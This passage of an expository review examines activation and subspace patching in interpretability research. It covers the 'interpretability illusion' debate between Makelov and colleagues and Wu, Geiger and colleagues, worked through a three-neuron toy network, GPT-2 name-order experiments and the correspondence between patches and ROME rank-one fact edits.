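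The sphere depends on the two blocks being perpendicular. If the alignment map is an arbitrary invertible matrix, as Grant and colleagues allow, the edit can be longer than the whole difference.

### Whole-state patches and the rest of the run

A whole-state patch always puts a natural activation at its own site, but the rest of the run still comes from the base input. The two-block condition therefore applies again, with the patched position as one block and the layer's other positions as the second.

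These blocks rarely combine freely in a language model. If we replace the state at an adjective, the states at later words may already contain information that attention brought from the old adjective. A mismatch can also occur at a single position. If we replace the hidden activation of an MLP layer, the layer adds its output to a residual stream that still comes from the base input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish sites by whether patching them leaves some of the base run's activations in place. Patching all positions of a layer reproduces the source's output exactly, provided the two inputs have the same length and aligned positions. Patching only some positions doesn't guarantee this. In Pythia-410m, on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, they patched only the adjective and the verb. At layers 14 and 15, this changed the output by 120.3 and 121.7 percent as much as replacing the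 entire input would, so the mixed run's output was further from the base's than the source's output was. This happened in only one of the seven models they compared.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Even if the vector makes the activation at one position equal another prompt's, the activation at the next position almost surely differs from that prompt's.

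### What "activation manifold" can mean

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, such as a curve or the surface of a ball. Interpretability researchers use "activation manifold" more loosely, and whether a patched activation lies outside it depends on which set of activations they mean.

The strictest definition of the activation manifold is the set of activations that some input produces exactly. For a language model, this set consists of separate points rather than a surface. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, observe that a finite vocabulary gives countably many token sequences, so the set of activations is also countable and has dimension zero. This argument doesn't apply to vision models. Mishra and colleagues also use countability to prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces a steered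 activation.

Subspace patches have the same problem under this definition. Suppose that no two inputs share the same p or the same q. Then a patched vector can match a natural activation only if both parts come from the same input, so every swap between different inputs produces a vector outside the set, even if it is only a billionth of a unit from a natural activation. Because nearly every patch violates this condition, it can't be used to distinguish harmless patches from harmful ones.

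A usable definition therefore needs a tolerance. We might accept any vector within some distance of a natural activation, or any vector in a region where natural activations are dense. Requiring density excludes rare but possible combinations, such as the cow on sand. A tolerance wide enough to include natural activations missing from the sample may also include vectors that no input produces.

All of these sets depend on the inputs. If the AND network never received (1, 1), a swap between the activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) along the rotated axes could still give (0.60, 1.28). That activation would now be unnatural, even though the weights and the patch had not changed. Kumar and colleagues used a single prompt format and only problems that the model answered correctly, so a vector that never occurs on those problems might still occur in ordinary text. Grant and colleagues narrow the set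 further by comparing a patched activation only with natural activations of the class that the intervention should produce. A vector can then count as divergent even if an input from another class produces it.

### Evidence on the shape of the natural set

Whether activations lie near a smooth surface is an empirical question, and most of the evidence concerns only part of it. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius r. On a smooth surface of dimension k, this count grows like r^k, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a straight line of slope k. They found significant changes in slope and therefore rejected a low-curvature manifold for all four models. For three of them, they also rejected a fibre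 bundle, a looser structure in which the slope can fall but not rise as r grows.

Embeddings are only the starting vectors, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that later layers do arrange activations on a low-dimensional manifold. It relies on estimates of the activations' intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. Schulte and Rügamer give a strong reason to distrust such estimates. A network layer can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, so it can't raise the dimension of a set. Yet the usual estimates rise over the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They must therefore reflect something other than dimension, possibly how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Later activations may still lie near a low-dimensional surface, but these estimates don't show that they do.

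Other work makes weaker, local claims. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that embeddings with similar meanings lie near a surface or a small union of surfaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with ten main directions of variation, to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that groups of regions trace curved surfaces. A good fit is weaker evidence than passing a test that could have failed. Robinson and colleagues make this point about manifold-learning algorithms, which find some smooth structure in any data.

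The clearest curves each represent a single variable. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages the residual stream at layer 2 for each number of characters in a line of text, and the averages follow a smooth curve. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds a similar spiral only at layers 18 to 22, and it fades by layer 26. For such a variable, a patch should copy the entire subspace that contains the curve, because copying only one direction can produce an activation off the curve, as with the circle.

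However, a curve through averages needn't pass near any individual activation. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that the activations behind one average may form separate clusters, and the average could then lie in the empty space between them.

A curve may also belong to a variable other than the one under study. Kumar and colleagues compared named shapes, and in every strongly supported comparison the favored shape was a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). They then removed the directions of related concepts and refitted the shapes. In 81 percent of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not rise, and they count these shapes as inherited from the related concepts. We would expect this result if arithmetic variables overlap instead of occupying blocks that combine freely.

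Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, in effect swapped coordinates on a large scale. They took a sample of natural activations and shuffled each coordinate's values among them separately. Each coordinate kept the same set of values across the sample, so checking one coordinate at a time would not reveal the shuffling. They then measured how much the layers lengthened each vector. Natural activations usually grow moderately, whereas shuffled ones grow less or even shrink.

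A simple threshold on this growth separated the two kinds almost perfectly at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The usual score for such a classifier (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) exceeded 0.9 at 34 of the 41 layers listed. It fell to about 0.5 at the first layer listed for OLMo and the last for Qwen. The experiment recombines thousands of coordinates at once, while a subspace patch recombines only two blocks, and a shuffled vector could be very rare rather than impossible. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that natural activations fill anything like a box along the neuron axes.

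Finlayson and colleagues also found that the layers stretch the space between two natural activations, so each sits in its own basin, while pairs of shuffled activations mostly share one. This fits the idea that natural activations form many separate regions better than the idea that they form a single connected surface, and a swap between two regions can produce an activation in the gap between them. Later layers gradually bring the growth of shuffled activations closer to the natural rate, so part of the deviation at the patched site may disappear before it reaches the output.

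## A three-unit network in which several directions pass the same test

Makelov and colleagues use a network with only three hidden neurons to show how a subspace patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't seem to use. The network takes a number x and has no nonlinear function:

h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output y always equals its input x. Its natural activations are the vectors (x, 0, x), which form a line in three-dimensional space.

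### Disconnected and dormant directions

The third neuron carries x from input to output. The first also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is 0 on every input, although setting it to any other value would change the output.

Makelov and colleagues define two kinds of direction to describe this:

- A direction is disconnected if setting the activation's component along it to any value leaves the output unchanged, whatever the input.
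- A direction is dormant if replacing that component with its value on another input almost always leaves the output about the same, but some other value would change the output substantially.

The h₁ direction is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The h₂ direction is dormant because swapping its value between two inputs replaces 0 with 0, but setting h₂ to 1 would raise the output by 2. Whether a direction is disconnected depends only on the computation after the site, while dormancy also depends on the inputs, since h₂ would no longer be dormant if an input made it vary. For the argument that follows, the disconnected direction must also vary with the input, as h₁ does.

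### Three patches with the same output

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the hidden layer represents x. The base input is x and the source input is x′, so a successful patch should make the network output x′. For a single direction v of length one, the formula for a subspace patch becomes

h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b)) v

In this network, h_s − h_b is always (x′ − x, 0, x′ − x).

Patching along h₃ replaces the third number and gives (x, 0, x′). The output is x′, as we would expect.

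The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The difference between source and base has the component (x′ − x)/√2 along this direction, so the intervention adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two neurons. The third neuron still holds x, so the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x, which is again x′.

Along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the patch copies the whole difference, because the difference lies entirely in that direction. The result is the source's own activation. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the three patches give:

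| Direction | Patched vector | For x = 1, x′ = 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the h₃ neuron | (x, 0, x′) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (x′, 0, x′) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The second patch works by turning variation in h₁ into a change in h₂. Patching h₁ alone, or h₁ and h₂ together, gives (x′, 0, x), and patching h₂ alone changes nothing, so the output remains x in all three cases. h₂ changes only when the patch copies the sum of the two neurons and leaves their difference at its old value.

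Only half of the difference between x and x′ reaches h₂, so the weight of 2 on h₂ makes the effect exactly the right size. An unequal mixture of h₁ and h₂ would transfer less than half. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture is best whenever a patch combines one disconnected direction with one perpendicular direction that is constant on the data.

Many other directions pass the same test. Patching along (a, b, c), scaled to length one, changes the output by x′ − x times

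(a + c)(2b + c) / (a² + b² + c²)

The patch succeeds for all x and x′ when this fraction is 1. For example, the direction (8, 2, 3) gives 11 × 7 / 77 = 1. Infinitely many directions satisfy this condition, and some that don't satisfy it change the output by more than x′ − x.

Lange, Makelov and Nanda (2023), in *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, first presented this network with its neurons in a different order and its inputs limited to −1 and 1. With these inputs, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from −1 into 1 gives (0, −1, 1), and patching from 1 into −1 gives (0, 1, −1). The first neuron, which normally varies with the input, is now always 0, and the variation has moved to the second, which is normally always 0. They call this an illusion because the patch succeeds through the dormant second neuron and leaves the third, which carries x, unchanged. But they acknowledge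 that the label is a judgement call, and that one could also regard the patch as working as intended.

### Which patches stay on the natural line

Of the three patches, only the one along (1, 0, 1)/√2 always gives a natural activation. The patch along h₃ gives (x, 0, x′), in which the first neuron still holds the old value and the third holds the new one. No input produces this activation unless x = x′. So leaving the natural set can't distinguish the supposedly illusory direction from the supposedly faithful one.

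The h₃ patch even ends farther from the natural activations. It gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the closest natural activation, (3, 0, 3), while (3, 2, 1) is 2.45 from its closest, (2, 0, 2). No patch between these two inputs can end farther from the natural line than the h₃ patch does, because all such patches lie on a sphere of radius 2.83 with a diameter on that line.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about the geometry of representations. They use the term data-induced submanifold for the set of activations that inputs can produce, and say that in this network it is the same line. They write that interchange interventions "will operate on this submanifold by construction".

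A whole-state patch always gives a natural activation at the patched site, but this is generally false for subspace patches. The product condition requires the natural line to be the product of its projections onto v and onto the plane perpendicular to v. This holds only if one of the projections is a single point, so v must either run along the line or be perpendicular to it. In the perpendicular case the patch changes nothing, so (1, 0, 1)/√2 is the only direction along which a patch has an effect and always gives a natural activation.

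The statement is true in a weaker sense, since a patch takes the size of its edit from the difference between two natural activations, but the chosen direction v determines which way the edit moves the activation.

### The null-space test

Wu and colleagues object mainly to the test that Makelov and colleagues propose for detecting the illusion in an MLP layer. In this test, the researcher splits the patched direction v into a part in the null space of the down-projection and a part in its row space, then patches along the row-space part alone. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on variation that doesn't reach the rest of the network, which suggests an illusion. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against one.

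In the three-unit network, the output weights (0, 2, 1) take the place of the down-projection. The row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the null space is the plane perpendicular to it. Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, which they split as follows:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right is the null-space part and the second is the row-space part. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the dot product of the row-space part with the difference (4, 0, 4) is 0.8. The edit is therefore 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2), which gives the activation (1, 0.32, 1.16) and an output of 1.8. The output moves only 20 percent of the way from 1 to 5, so h₃ appears to be an illusion too.

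Their explanation is that natural activations usually vary partly within the null space of later computations. A direction that follows this variation will also have a null-space part, and they see no reason to count that against it.

But this calculation uses a row-space part of length 0.45, and the patching formula requires a vector of length one. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the row-space part spans, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Once we scale the vector to length one, the edit becomes (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is then 5, so the entire effect remains.

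The table gives the results of both versions of the test for all three directions. Wu and colleagues report only the 1.8. The other outputs are new calculations that appear in neither paper.

| Direction | Row-space part | Output, part left unscaled | Output, part scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the h₃ neuron | (0, 0.40, 0.20) | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.57, 0.28) | 2.6 (40%) | 5 (100%) |
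| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, 0.28, 0.14) | 1.4 (10%) | 5 (100%) |

Without scaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps twice as much of its effect as h₃ does, and the only direction that stays on the natural line keeps the least. With scaling, the test can't distinguish the directions, because the row space is a single line and every direction with a nonzero component in it gives the same scaled vector. Patching along that vector replaces the base's output with the source's.

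Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code scales both parts to length one, and they expect this to make h₃ look even more illusory. In this network, the scaling makes h₃ look less illusory. Their expectation may come from their formula for the difference between the original patch and the row-space patch, which multiplies the source-base difference along the null-space part by the effect of the row-space part on the output. For h₃ the formula gives 0.8(x′ − x), or 2(x′ − x) with the scaled parts. But it holds only when the parts add up to v, and the scaled parts don't.

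Makelov and colleagues also suggest checking whether the row-space part is dormant by comparing how much activations vary along the two parts. This check also favours the wrong direction. After scaling, the component along the row-space part is 0.45x for every direction. Along the null-space part, it is 0.89x for h₃ but only 0.55x for (1, 1, 0)/√2. Relative to the null-space part, the row-space part therefore looks more dormant for h₃ than for (1, 1, 0)/√2.

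Both checks fail because they equate the row-space part with the dormant direction. In this network the dormant direction is h₂, while the row-space part lies along (0, 2, 1) and varies with x. Wu and colleagues are thus right that the test doesn't single out h₃ as faithful, though their calculation doesn't follow the test as Makelov and colleagues define it. The checks won't necessarily fail in language models, where an MLP layer's row space has hundreds of dimensions, so even the scaled row-space part may lose most of the effect.

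### Rotating the hidden layer

The choice of h₃ as the faithful direction also depends on the coordinates. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues describe the same hidden layer using three other perpendicular directions of length one:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

On input x, the components along d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 0.71x, −1.22x and 0, and their output weights are 1.41, 0 and 1.73. The network now seems to carry x along d₁, the supposedly illusory direction. The component along d₂ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and d₃ is dormant.

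The h₃ direction can then be written as the sum of a disconnected vector along d₂ and a dormant vector along d₃:

(0, 0, 1) = (1, −1, 2)/3 + (−1, 1, 1)/3

A patch along h₃ leaves the d₁ component unchanged and succeeds by activating d₃. Someone who started with the rotated coordinates could therefore call h₃ an illusion for the same reasons that Lange, Makelov and Nanda gave in the original coordinates.

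Patching a larger subspace doesn't help. We saw that patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect on the output, but this doesn't count against d₁ in particular, because patching d₂ and d₃ together also has no effect, even though their plane contains h₃. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching d₂ and d₃ gives (3, −2, 5), and the output is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between faithful, disconnected and dormant directions is artificial in this example. The conference version of their paper flips the sign of the weight on h₂ but keeps the same argument. They note there that anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces has to treat the original and rotated networks as analytically identical. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

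Wu and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from a different rotation. They keep h₃ and replace the first two axes with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The three resulting axes contribute x, −x and x to the output. The first and third contributions are both copies of the input, and the second cancels one of them. A high-level model with a single variable x can therefore align with either copy.

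Wu and colleagues think the network has more than one correct abstraction. A successful set of interchange interventions shows that a high-level model predicts the network's behaviour under those interventions, but it doesn't rule out other models or alignments. More interventions can rule out some of these. For example, patching h₂ never changes the output, and patching along (−1, 1, 0)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 gives −3. But they expect that sufficiently complex networks will still have several fully correct abstractions.

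Makelov and colleagues respond that the parts of a real transformer give us a reason to prefer some coordinates over others. All three neurons in the toy network belong to one layer, so we can freely rotate them together. In their language-model example, h₃ corresponds to attention heads, which send information past an MLP layer through the residual stream, and h₁ and h₂ correspond to directions inside that MLP layer. Exchanging these roles would require a rotation that mixes the activations of attention heads and MLP neurons, which other research suggests have different functions.

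They also think it unlikely that many networks contain two subspaces with strong effects that almost exactly cancel. Both arguments depend on evidence about trained transformers, and neither gives a reason to prefer h₃ in the three-unit network. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* likewise says that the reason for preferring one direction comes from prior beliefs about which units are meaningful, not from the abstract example.

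### The network as a data structure

We can also treat the hidden layer as the stored state of a data structure and x as the abstract value it represents. The representation invariant is then:

I(h): h₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₃

The first layer establishes this invariant for every input. The second layer must output x on valid states, but it can output anything on other states.

On valid states, h₁, h₃ and 2h₂ + h₃ all equal x, so any of them could serve as the abstraction function. So could h₁ + h₂, the quantity that a patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 copies. They differ once a patch breaks the invariant:

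| State | h₁ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ | 2h₂ + h₃ (the output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 5), valid | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 5), after patching h₃ | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 2, 1), after patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The state (3, 2, 1) represents no number until someone extends the abstraction function beyond the valid states. The researcher chooses one extension, such as h₃ or h₁ + h₂, by choosing a direction to patch. The output weights give another, 2h₂ + h₃. A patch that breaks the invariant tests whether these two extensions agree at the patched state.

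The network's behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't determine its extension. For example, the weight on h₂ always multiplies 0 on ordinary inputs. Changing that weight from 2 to 0 would leave every ordinary output the same, but the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would give 1 instead of 5. Similarly, with output weights (1, 0, 0), the network would still copy its input, but patching h₃ would have no effect.

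We could defend h₃ by weakening the invariant, much as the array set allows any numbers in its unused cells. The output never depends on h₁, so we could drop the requirement that h₁ = h₃ and keep only h₂ = 0. The output equals h₃ whenever h₂ = 0, and a patch along h₃ always preserves that condition. The state (1, 0, 5) is then valid and represents 5, while (3, 2, 1) is still invalid.

But we can defend the other direction in the same way. Suppose we require only that h₁ = h₂ + h₃. Every natural activation satisfies this condition, and the output equals h₁ + h₂ in every state that satisfies it. A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 preserves the condition because it adds the same amount to h₁ and h₂. Under this condition, (3, 2, 1) is valid and represents 5, and (1, 0, 5) is invalid.

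Each weakened invariant allows a plane that contains the natural line, and the second layer satisfies its obligation on both planes. The condition h₂ = 0 is simpler to state, but only because it refers to a single neuron. That might be a reason to prefer it in an MLP layer, where the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special, but this layer has no nonlinearity.

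## Evidence from language models that patches open dormant pathways, and the replies

Unlike the three-unit network, GPT-2 Small gives a reason to prefer one direction over another, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already traced how it solves indirect object identification. Makelov and colleagues chose an MLP layer that seemed to play no significant part in the task and searched it for a direction that would still pass a patching test.

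### A direction in an apparently unused layer

According to the earlier analysis, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated name), detect whether the repeated name came first or second and write this into the residual stream at the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The layer-8 MLP lies between the two groups. It receives the signal as part of its input, but the signal also reaches the name movers directly, because the MLP only adds its own output to the stream.

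Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction among the MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They built their sentences from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, half for training and half for testing. They trained on two templates and tested on a third. A direction that works on the test set therefore can't depend on the training names or wording.

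Their main measure is the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference, averaged over the test sentences. For each sentence it is 1 − d′/d, where d is the difference before the patch and d′ the difference after it. A negative value means that the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right answer.

| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
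| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model, but copying it along a single direction removes almost half of the correct name's lead. Most of this effect depends on variation that doesn't reach the rest of the network, since the effect shrinks by 71 percent when the patch uses only the row-space part of the direction. The residual direction keeps 91 percent of its effect under a similar test.

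We can estimate how much the null space contributes. The row-space part of the MLP direction has length 0.75 and the null-space part 0.65. Let r and n be the components of the source-base difference along these two parts, before any rescaling. The full patch changes the MLP's output by n + r times a fixed vector. The patch along the rescaled row-space part changes it by r/0.75², or 1.78r, times the same vector. If the logit difference responds in proportion, 1.78r/(n + r) equals 13.5/46.7. Then r supplies about 16 percent of the effect and the null-space variation about 84 percent. (This is a new calculation, not one from the paper.)

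Makelov and colleagues also projected the MLP's output onto the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Without a patch, the output along this direction depends only weakly on which name came first. With the patch, it differs strongly between the two orders, with the sign reversed. The patch has opened a dormant pathway, since the layer now sends a signal that it hardly sends on natural inputs.

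### Why the residual direction looks different

Makelov and colleagues computed the attention direction as an average gradient of the name movers' attention scores. They did not train it to change the model's answers, so it also provides a check on the learned residual direction. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions, and patching along the attention direction gives a decrease of 111.5 percent. Among the heads and MLPs they examined, only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts along the learned residual direction for the two name orders, so this direction links the heads that supply the signal to those that use it.

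The null-space test is less clear-cut in the residual stream than in an MLP. Every direction in the stream after layer 8 is read by some later component, so there is no exact null space to remove. Instead, the test uses the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads read to compute their attention patterns. The learned direction has 91 percent of its length in this subspace, whereas a random direction would have about half. But choosing those three heads required prior knowledge of the circuit, which a researcher using DAS to discover a circuit doesn't have.

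Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. At the last token, that one vector contains everything that earlier layers contribute, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch, whereas signals can bypass a patched MLP. This doesn't show that the patched vector is natural, though. Tanyel and Ayvaz also point out that patching the learned residual direction has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream.

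### Larger subspaces and random weights

Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces at both sites to test whether the MLP represents name order in a subspace too large for one direction to capture. The MLP subspace gave a decrease of 62 percent and an interchange accuracy of 13 percent, while the residual subspace gave a decrease of 190 percent and an accuracy of 89 percent.

They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, so patching it copies everything the original patch did and more. The results barely changed in the residual stream, at 200 and 86 percent, but fell to 17 and 2 percent in the MLP.

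Copying more of the source removed the effect because the larger patch copies the null-space and row-space components separately. Each takes its own source value, so variation in the null space can no longer push the row-space component to a new value. The same happened in the three-unit network, where patching h₁ and h₂ together had no effect, although patching their sum did. If those 100 dimensions of the MLP had contained a usable signal, a patch that also copied the surrounding dimensions should have kept it.

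In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a copy of the MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the same length as the real layer's. They kept the real layer in place because a random one could garble the model's text. They trained a direction on the random layer's hidden neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the one in the trained MLP.

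This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful patch reveals something the layer has learned, because the random layer has learned nothing about names. Its hidden activation contains the name order only because its input does, and a linear map can turn almost any change in that activation into a useful output. DAS needs only these two conditions to succeed. The reply by Wu and colleagues doesn't discuss the experiment.

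### Interchange accuracy and the logit measure

Wu and colleagues focus their reply on the last column of the table, where interchange accuracy in the MLP never exceeds 4.2 percent, although the model solves 91.6 percent of the sentences. In earlier work on the language model Alpaca, they found accuracies of around 85 percent, even on inputs unlike the training data, so they regard 4.2 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure. If DAS found nothing, its result can't have misled anyone who used the standard score.

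Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four heads write the position signal and three others mainly read it, so changing one of them may not change the answer. If three components each reduced the logit difference by about half its original value, and their effects added up, the wrong name would have the higher logit.

The reply's measurements support this point. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 and got 0 percent accuracy every time. Yet leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the accuracy of the remaining heads more than leaving out any other head, and the earlier circuit analysis had also identified these two. Together they reached less than 20 percent. The MLP direction had higher interchange accuracy than any single head in its layer, including those in the accepted circuit. So low accuracy at one component can't show that the component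 is uninvolved. These results also don't show that the MLP is involved in the way those heads are.

Wu and colleagues also object to the logit measure. Suppose the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. If the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by 50 percent, from 0.02 to 0.01, though the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Because the measure averages fractional changes, a sentence for which the model gave the two names almost equal probabilities can count as much as one for which it gave one name nearly all the probability.

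The example is valid, but GPT-2 Small's logits for the two names are rarely that close on this task. The average logit difference on the test set is about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name. A decrease of 46.7 percent leaves a difference of 1.76, or odds of about 6 to 1, so the model would usually still choose the correct name, but with less confidence. High values can also be misleading. Patching the attention direction decreases the logit difference by 111.5 percent on average but changes the answer in only 45.1 percent of cases. Anyone using the measure should report the accuracy beside it, as the original table does.

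### The replication

Wu and colleagues repeated the search with 200 training pairs, using the original scripts to generate sentences. Interchange accuracy was 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP's hidden neurons. A variant of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use gave 61 and 1 percent. These results are close to the 74.8 and 4.2 percent in the original table.

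They also tried the MLP's input and output, and both scored 0 percent in every layer. It makes sense for the hidden neurons to score higher than the output, because the down-projection has already removed the null-space variation from the output, so a patch there can't use it to activate anything. But the scores are too low to be strong evidence.

The replication reports interchange accuracies but omits the results that started the argument, which are the logit differences for the patches and the separate results for the row-space part. The participants in this exchange accept the figures of 46.7, 13.5 and −8 percent but disagree about whether they describe an illusion.

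### Activation statistics

As further evidence for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues compared how natural activations vary along the null-space and row-space parts of the MLP direction. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly, so they concluded that the row-space part is dormant by comparison.

Wu and colleagues reply that activation statistics can't establish causes. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept sometimes had little or no effect on tasks that used the concept.

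This is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from the distributions alone, but the case for a hidden pathway has other support. It follows from the weights alone that the null-space part has no effect by itself. The drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent and the change in the MLP's output both come from interventions. The objection mainly weakens the claim that the pathway is dormant. A direction that varies little on these sentences might still have an effect on them, and the 13.5 percent suggests that it has a small one. It might have a much larger effect on other text.

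### Factual recall with one pair of facts

In a second set of experiments, Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They selected 40 pairs of facts across eight relations, using only facts the model recalled correctly. For each pair and each layer they tested, they trained one direction in the MLP. They then copied the activation's component along that direction from the last token of one subject, such as "Colosseum", to the last token of the other, such as "Eiffel Tower", to try to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

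The learned directions often succeeded, but their row-space parts alone did not. Copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the scores of the two cities. The difference between the two subjects' activations lay mostly in the null space and had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the null-space part of the learned direction.

Wu and colleagues would not endorse this design. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same pair of facts, so it probably doesn't work for other pairs. The design also tests an uninteresting high-level model that always returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to fit such a model perfectly without explaining anything.

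A short calculation shows why they are probably right. With only one pair, the difference Δ between source and base is a single fixed vector. Let Δ₀ be the part of Δ in the null space of the down-projection W, and let u be any unit vector in W's row space that is perpendicular to Δ. A patch along an equal mix of Δ₀/‖Δ₀‖ and u adds ½‖Δ₀‖Wu to the MLP's output. If ‖Δ₀‖ is 0.9‖Δ‖, the added vector is 0.45‖Δ‖Wu. DAS can therefore choose u to push the output in almost any direction, up to a limited size, regardless of what information the layer holds about towers or cities.

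Both sides could accept this calculation. Wu and colleagues take it as a reason to train on many examples and test on new ones. Makelov and colleagues did this in their experiment on names and still found a direction that depends on the null space. They also examined overfitting by training on sentences with only two names and one template. Scores were then much higher on the training sentences than on the full test set, but even the training scores remained low in layers far from layer 8. Overfitting makes these directions easier to find, but it can't explain the one in layer 8.

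### Rank-one fact editing

Training on one fact at a time is normal in fact editing, where the aim is to change what a model believes rather than to explain it. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits the down-projection W of one MLP layer. It replaces W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, and this is why researchers call the edit rank-one. For a hidden activation h, the new output is

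Wh + (b · h)a

The edit adds a multiple of the vector a, and b determines that multiple for each activation. ROME sets both vectors so that the subject's activation produces an output that leads to the new fact. Among the edits that do this, it uses the one whose added output varies least over typical activations.

Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch along a direction in the MLP has a matching edit. Let a be the change the patch makes to the MLP's output, let h_b be the base activation, and choose any b for which b · h_b = 1. The edit then adds exactly a on the base.

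In the three-unit network, for example, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The base activation is (1, 0, 1), so we can take a = 4 and b = (1, 0, 0). This changes the weights to (4, 2, 1), so the network outputs 5 on input 1. The edit connects the first neuron, whose output weight was previously zero, to the output.

Unlike a patch, the edit is permanent. The edited network outputs 5x on every input x, so it is wrong everywhere except at 0. In a language model, the edit also acts at every token, and side effects could easily have spoiled the match. But on the 40 pairs of facts, the patches and their matching edits changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amounts.

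The converse holds only approximately. An ordinary patch can't always reproduce a ROME edit, because its direction must have length one, which limits how much it can add. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed a vector v of any length and replaced each activation h with h − (v · h)v. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME. Its effect came almost entirely from the null-space part of v. Without that part, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

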